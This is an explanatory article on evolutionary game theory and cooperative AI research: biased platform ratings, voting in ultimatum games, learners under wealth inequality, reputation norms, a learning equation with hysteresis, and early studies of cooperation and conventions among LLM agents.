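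RE-LINK plans online experiments and tests on real-world data, according to CORDIS, but its published work so far is mostly theoretical. Besides the paper by Dantas Franco and colleagues, which the same grant funded, CORDIS's *Responsible Link-Recommendations in Dynamic Environments* lists three publications, one each on collective cooperation, predictions that change the behaviour they predict, and biased ratings. Members of the Prosocial Dynamics Lab are also developing new link recommendation algorithms and studying how existing ones affect cooperation.

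### Biased ratings on service platforms

Algorithms that suggest contacts can also affect how visible minority groups are, a problem Santos addressed in a talk at the Network Science Institute. A similar problem arises on platforms such as Airbnb and Uber, where customers may rate some groups unfairly. Ratings on these platforms help strangers trust each other, much like reputations in indirect reciprocity. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) asked what a platform can do if it cannot remove the bias from its ratings.

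Each interaction in their model has four steps:

1. The platform shows a user a list of k providers. It guarantees k_G places to providers rated Good, and k_M of those places to Good providers from a marginalised group. It fills the rest of the list at random.
2. The user picks a provider from the list. Each Good provider has a weight of 1 and each Bad provider a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the rating sensitivity, or how much users care about ratings.
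3. The provider makes either a high or a low effort.
4. The user reports the effort, which replaces the provider's previous rating. Low effort earns a Bad rating and high effort a Good one, except that hard-working marginalised providers wrongly receive a Bad rating with probability ε, the rating bias.

With γ = 0.8, the weights on a list of three Good and two Bad providers add up to 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4. The user picks each Good provider about 29% of the time (1/3.4) and each Bad one about 6% (0.2/3.4). If one of the Good providers receives an unfair Bad rating, its chance of being picked from that list falls from 29% to about 8%. It is also less likely to appear on the next list.

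Smit and Santos simulated 20 marginalised providers and 20 from a dominant group. Imitation and mutation work much as in Santos's other models, except that providers copy only members of their own group. Each job brings in 1.2 and high effort costs 1, so providers keep 0.2 per job with high effort and 1.2 with low effort. High effort is therefore more profitable only if it brings more than six times as many jobs. At γ = 0.8, users are only five times as likely to choose a Good provider as a Bad one on the same list, so the platform has to make up the difference by giving Good providers more places.

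If neither the platform nor its users pay attention to ratings, nobody works hard. Smit and Santos also tested lists of ten with a rating bias of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.6. When five places were guaranteed to Good providers, the bias created a real difference in behaviour, because the dominant group mostly worked hard and the marginalised group did not. Smit and Santos suggest that marginalised providers had too little to gain from working hard, since they struggled to keep a Good rating and got too few extra places when they had one. When all ten places were guaranteed to Good providers, both groups mostly worked hard.

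### The price of ignoring group membership

To compare designs, the authors measured user experience by the long-run share of providers who make a high effort. This counts all providers equally, including those whom users rarely pick. They measured fairness by the demographic parity ratio, which divides the worse-off group's average earnings by the better-off group's, after subtracting the cost of effort from both. If the groups average 8 and 10, the ratio is 0.8, and a ratio of 1 means equality.

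When ratings are biased, a platform that ignores group membership (k_M = 0) faces a trade-off between user experience and fairness. Guaranteeing more places to Good providers always improved the user experience. It also improved fairness at first, because it encouraged marginalised providers to work hard. But once both groups mostly worked hard, further guaranteed places added little incentive and mainly excluded people with unfair Bad ratings, so every further improvement for users made the outcome less fair.

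Guaranteeing some of the Good places to marginalised providers largely removed the trade-off. With lists of 20 and γ = 0.8, the fairest number of guaranteed places was 3 when the rating bias was 0.15 and 9 when it was 0.5. Users were barely affected, because the list still contained as many Good providers as before. The exception was when a platform guaranteed very many places and the bias was low. Dominant providers then appeared almost as often with a Bad rating as with a Good one, so they had little reason to try.

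The ratio peaked sharply at the best number of guaranteed places, so a platform with a wrong estimate of the bias could correct too little or too much. Smit and Santos set the true bias at 0.35 and gave the platform only a range around it. Even when the range ran from 0 to 0.7, guaranteeing places to marginalised providers gave a better worst case than ignoring group membership. For ranges no wider than about 0.09 to 0.61, optimising for the average or for the worst case made little difference.

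These results show that a platform can cope with an imprecise estimate of the bias. But the true value was always in the middle of the range, so a platform that consistently overestimates the bias might do worse. The test also assumed that the platform knows how long a list its users consider and how much they care about ratings.

Smit and Santos acknowledge several other simplifications. Providers never join or leave the platform, and they cannot organise collectively. The user population is effectively infinite, which may not suit small markets. Users also cannot see which group a provider belongs to before choosing, although in reality they often can see or guess. This last assumption is especially important because it means that discrimination in the model occurs only in the ratings. If users also avoided marginalised providers on the list, guaranteed places would presumably help less.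 Smit and Santos cite research on online hiring which found that employers' gender biases could weaken the effect of a fair ranking.

Santos had earlier co-written *End-to-End Bias Mitigation in Candidate Recommender Systems with Fairness Gates* (Arafan, Graus and colleagues, 2022), which addressed bias in systems that recommend candidates for jobs. Guaranteeing some candidates a place corrects only the final list, but bias can enter earlier, for example if a system learns from past decisions that favoured men. The "end-to-end" approach in the title considers fairness throughout the process that leads to a ranking.

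## What does evolutionary game theory offer to cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people. Much of it uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn alongside each other from rewards. Evolutionary game theory can help researchers work out which behaviours a group of such learners could end up with, and from which starting points. Santos has applied it to bargaining, collective risks and reputation. On his website, he lists talks on bias and fairness in AI but states no view on AI risk, safety or regulation.

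### Voting on an offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often reject low ones. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) studied a version in which one proposer faces a group of responders. The offer passes only if enough responders vote for it, and the group then shares it equally.

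The voting rule can greatly change a group's chance of accepting a low offer. Suppose nine responders each have a 70% chance of accepting it. The offer is almost certain to pass if one vote is enough, but it passes only 4% of the time if all nine must agree.

The researchers recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, 100 for each combination of group size and voting rule. Each person named an offer to make as proposer and the lowest offer they would accept as responder:

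| Players | Votes needed | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 of 9 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

People offered significantly more under the stricter rule in both group sizes (p < 0.001). They also demanded more, but that increase was significant only in groups of five. The offers were still far from equal. In a group of ten, a proposer who offers 35.4% keeps 64.6%, and each responder gets about 4%.

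The artificial agents appear only in the accompanying model, where 100 players imitate each other and play in groups of ten. Proposers offer either 60% or 10%. Prosocial players offer 60% and reject 10%, asocial players offer 10% and accept anything, and generous players offer 60% and accept anything. When an offer needed few votes, almost all players became asocial. Prosocial and generous players became much more common when it needed eight or nine.

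Santos and his co-authors then set the rule at five votes and added agents with a fixed prosocial strategy. With ten of them among the 100 players, more than 80% of the population was prosocial in the long run, and the asocial basin of attraction disappeared. The researchers explained that others can copy the fixed agents, and that low offers fail more often when more responders reject them.

The first reason probably matters more at the start, because five prosocial responders rarely land in the same group when only a tenth of the population is prosocial. Imitation in this model is also nearly random. Each player proposes only one time in ten, so making low offers that are accepted earns just 0.05 more per game than making high ones. At β = 1, an asocial player who compares itself with a prosocial one copies it 49% of the time, while a prosocial player who compares itself with an asocial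 one copies it 51% of the time. Ten agents that never switch can easily outweigh this small difference. Santos and colleagues found similar results at β = 0.5 and β = 2, but the odds are nearly even at those values too. If people pay closer attention to payoffs, it may take more agents.

Real people may also respond differently. *The art of compensation* (2022) describes an experiment on a collective-risk dilemma in which groups of six included three AI agents that had previously managed to avoid the disaster. These groups succeeded no more often than all-human ones, but the people in them earned more on average, possibly because they relied on the agents to contribute.

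### Rich and poor learners

Agents in that model copy each other, whereas AI agents often learn from their own rewards. This doesn't always change the result. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of Fairness in Groups of Autonomous Learning Agents*, found that individual learners also make fairer offers when the group's voting rule is stricter. However, wealth inequality harmed cooperation among individual learners, although it helped people cooperate in an earlier evolutionary model as long as rich and poor could imitate each other.

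In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) simulated 200 agents playing a collective-risk dilemma in random groups of six. Average wealth was 1, but the richest 20% owned half the total, so a rich agent had 2.5 and a poor one 0.625. A contributor paid 10% of its wealth. Each group had to collect 0.3, the amount three contributors of average wealth would pay. If it fell short, every member lost 70% of its remaining wealth with probability r.

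Each agent kept one score for contributing and one for refusing. After each game, it added its payoff to the score of the action it had taken, and both scores fell by 0.1%. The higher an action's score, the more likely the agent was to choose it next time. Merhej and her co-authors chose this rule because it had successfully described how people learn in social dilemmas.

Unequal populations reached the target less often than equal ones at every level of risk. A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target and a poor agent's only 21%, so a group of six poor agents needs five contributors. About a quarter of all groups had only poor agents. At r = 0.3, poor agents contributed 41% of the time, and only 4.5% of the all-poor groups succeeded. Inequality would lower the success rate even if all agents contributed equally often. If everyone contributed 62% of the time, 85% of groups would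 succeed in an equal population and 63% in an unequal one.

The researchers also calculated the best equilibrium in which all rich agents behave alike and all poor agents behave alike. In this equilibrium, whenever there was a real dilemma, the rich always contributed and the poor contributed at most 40% of the time. The learners shared the burden more evenly, with the rich contributing 60–80% of the time and the poor 40–50%, but they reached the target less often.

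In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) found that inequality can help large groups succeed. As groups grew from 2 to 20 members, success in equal populations fell from 85% to about 40%. In unequal populations it stayed near 50% because, although larger groups are harder to coordinate, they are less likely to contain only poor agents.

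They also had half the agents learn as if the disaster were less likely than it was, and half as if it were more likely. Misperceiving the risk by 10 percentage points made little difference when the true risk was 30% or more. At a true risk of 50%, larger errors reduced contributions, success and remaining wealth, even though the average perception was still correct. In a related study, *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) found that agents at high risk contributed more, but not enough to make up for the lower contributions of agents at low risk.

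When agents mostly met others who perceived the risk as they did, the half that underestimated it suffered more disasters and became poorer than the other half. Without this sorting, both halves kept similar shares of their wealth.

Merhej and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which inequality also made it harder for groups to avoid a disaster. But they also cite evidence that rich people contribute too little and poor people too much, the opposite of what the learners did. So the model may be right that inequality makes disaster harder to avoid, but wrong about which people contribute too little.

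### Cooperation that leaves a minority out

Reputations can sustain cooperation within one group while excluding another. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a 90% majority and a 10% minority. Each social norm combined one of 16 rules for judging donations within a group with one of 16 rules for judging donations between groups, giving 256 norms. Each group could follow any of 16 strategies, so Smit and Santos checked 65,536 combinations (256 × 16 × 16) for stability, meaning that no single agent could gain by switching strategy. They used b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 1%.

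Some stable combinations were cooperative but very unfair. Suppose members of the majority help only each other and the minority never helps anyone. Without errors, 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9) end in a donation. If everyone gets one turn as donor and one as recipient, a member of the majority earns 0.9 × (5 − 1), or 3.6, on average, and a member of the minority earns nothing. Smit and Santos measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' earnings, which here is zero.

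The majority also had more influence. If the majority never helped anyone, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority could still cooperate when the minority never helped. The norms with the highest cooperation and fairness used either stern-judging or simple standing within groups, and either of them between groups. The rules within and between groups did not have to match, so a norm that treats outsiders differently can still lead to a fair outcome.

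A stable outcome is useful only if agents can reach it, so Smit and Santos next simulated 50 reinforcement learners, 45 of them in the majority group. Each estimated the value of helping and of refusing in four situations, defined by the recipient's group and reputation. Learning to help is hard because helping lowers an agent's payoff immediately, while any reward comes later from another agent. When an agent receives help, it attributes the reward to its last action as a donor, even if the two are unrelated.

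The researchers ran 50 simulations of 250,000 interactions each for every setting. Even with a benefit ten times the cost, learners under some norms did not consistently reach the fair cooperation predicted by the stability analysis. Learners under stern-judging came close to the predicted results. With stern-judging inside groups and simple standing between them, the runs ended in each of three patterns about equally often. When the benefit was smaller, success under stern-judging depended heavily on how many agents started out helping only those with good reputations. All of these simulations assume that everyone agrees about reputations, an assumption that is especially important for stern-judging.

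### The same equation for imitation and learning

These studies combine two research traditions case by case. In *Collective cooperative intelligence* (*PNAS*, 2025), Barfuss, Flack and colleagues made a general argument for combining them. Wolfram Barfuss designed and performed the research, and all fourteen authors, including Santos, wrote the paper.

Evolutionary game theory belongs to the tradition of complex systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Models in this tradition are often simple enough to solve with equations, but they usually leave out foresight and a changing environment, and they include cooperation as a predefined choice. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents can face rich environments where they have to discover which long sequences of actions amount to cooperation. But these simulations take a lot of computing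 power, and they involve so much chance and so many settings that researchers struggle to explain the results.

The two traditions share some mathematics. A population in which 40% of members cooperate corresponds to a single agent that cooperates 40% of the time. Imitation changes the first percentage and learning changes the second. Barfuss and his co-authors describe learning with this equation:

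new probability = old probability × exp(learning rate × prediction error) / Z

The prediction error is how much better or worse an action turns out than the agent expected, including its effect on future rewards. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.4, its learning rate is 0.5, and the prediction error is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The weight of cooperation becomes 0.4 × exp(0.5), or about 0.66, and the weight of defection stays at 0.6. Z is their sum, 1.26, so the new probability of cooperating is 0.66/1.26, or about 0.52. If 0.4 is instead the share of cooperators in a large population, and they earn 1 more than defectors, the same calculation describes one step of imitation.

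With two learners, each one's prediction errors depend on the other's current behavior. Researchers can solve the equation from many starting points to map the basins of attraction, without running a full simulation each time.

### Two agents and an environment that can collapse

Barfuss and his co-authors demonstrated this with two agents whose environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, each agent gains by defecting, but each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at every step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step. The chance of recovery is 1% per step, so the damage lasts 100 steps on average.

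What the agents learn depends on the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Losing 5 at every step forever counts as losing about 17 now at a discount factor of 0.7, since 5/(1 − 0.7) = 16.7, and about 33 at 0.85.

The researchers tried 250 random starting points for each discount factor. Below about 0.7, the agents always learned to defect, and above about 0.85 they always learned to cooperate. In between, they could learn either, depending on where they started. The agents didn't need reputations or punishment to cooperate, as long as they gave enough weight to future rewards.

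The researchers also changed the discount factor slowly while the agents kept learning. The agents switched to cooperation when it rose to about 0.83 and kept cooperating until it fell to about 0.7. This is hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the system's history as well as its current settings. A designer could therefore make agents care more about the future until they cooperate, then lower the discount factor somewhat without losing cooperation.

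Learning also slowed near the boundary between outcomes, an effect known as critical slowing down. At a discount factor of about 0.75, it took roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. In one example, two pairs of agents with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled after about 180 steps. They barely changed for another 200, and then one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection. A developer who stopped training during the pause would not have known what the agents were about to do.

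Barfuss and colleagues set out five areas for further research:

1. **Theory.** Find out how different learning rules are related, and which of their details matter for the group.
2. **Sudden changes.** Establish when hysteresis, abrupt shifts and similar effects occur, including in large systems, and how designers could use them.
3. **Thinking.** Add abilities such as curiosity, models of the world and reasoning about other minds, and test how they affect cooperation.
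4. **Large groups.** Find principles that let many different intelligent agents cooperate.
5. **Environments.** Identify which features of an environment help or hinder cooperation, and learn to reduce complicated environments to a few important states.

### Do the results apply to larger systems?

Barfuss and his co-authors think effects such as hysteresis very likely also occur in large learning systems, but they acknowledge that the conditions for this are unknown. They also say that little is known about cooperation among large numbers of reinforcement learners.

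The equation is an idealisation that averages out chance, as if each agent had unlimited experience before every update. Barfuss and his co-authors cite research that compared such equations with ordinary, noisy learning and found that the noise strongly helped agents learn to cooperate. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.85 may therefore not hold even for standard algorithms in the same two-state game, let alone in a larger one.

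Smit and Santos provide a useful test because they compared the equations' predictions with the behaviour of 50 noisy learners. The equations narrowed down the norms worth trying but could not predict which ones learners would reliably reach. The work on inequality also suggests caution, because changing how agents learn reversed the effect. The methods seem more transferable than the numerical results. Developers of large systems can start training from many different points, change settings in both directions, and keep watching after behaviour seems to have settled.

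Language-model agents fit these models less closely. The equation describes agents that change a little after every reward, whereas a deployed language model usually responds to its input without updating its parameters. Any resemblance between the group behaviour of language-model agents and the equation's predictions therefore has to be shown separately.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes (Hughes also co-wrote the *PNAS* paper) had language models play a donation game over several generations. The more successful agents survived, and new ones could see their strategies. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated much more than those based on GPT-4o, and results also varied between runs of the same model. One would expect this variation between runs if there were several basins of attraction, but it doesn't prove that there are.

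Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same name. Populations settled on shared names, and a small committed minority could make them switch names. This resembles the effect of fixed-strategy agents in Santos's models. But agents don't have to give anything up to agree on a name, so the experiment doesn't show that a few committed agents could get language models to make sacrifices for each other.
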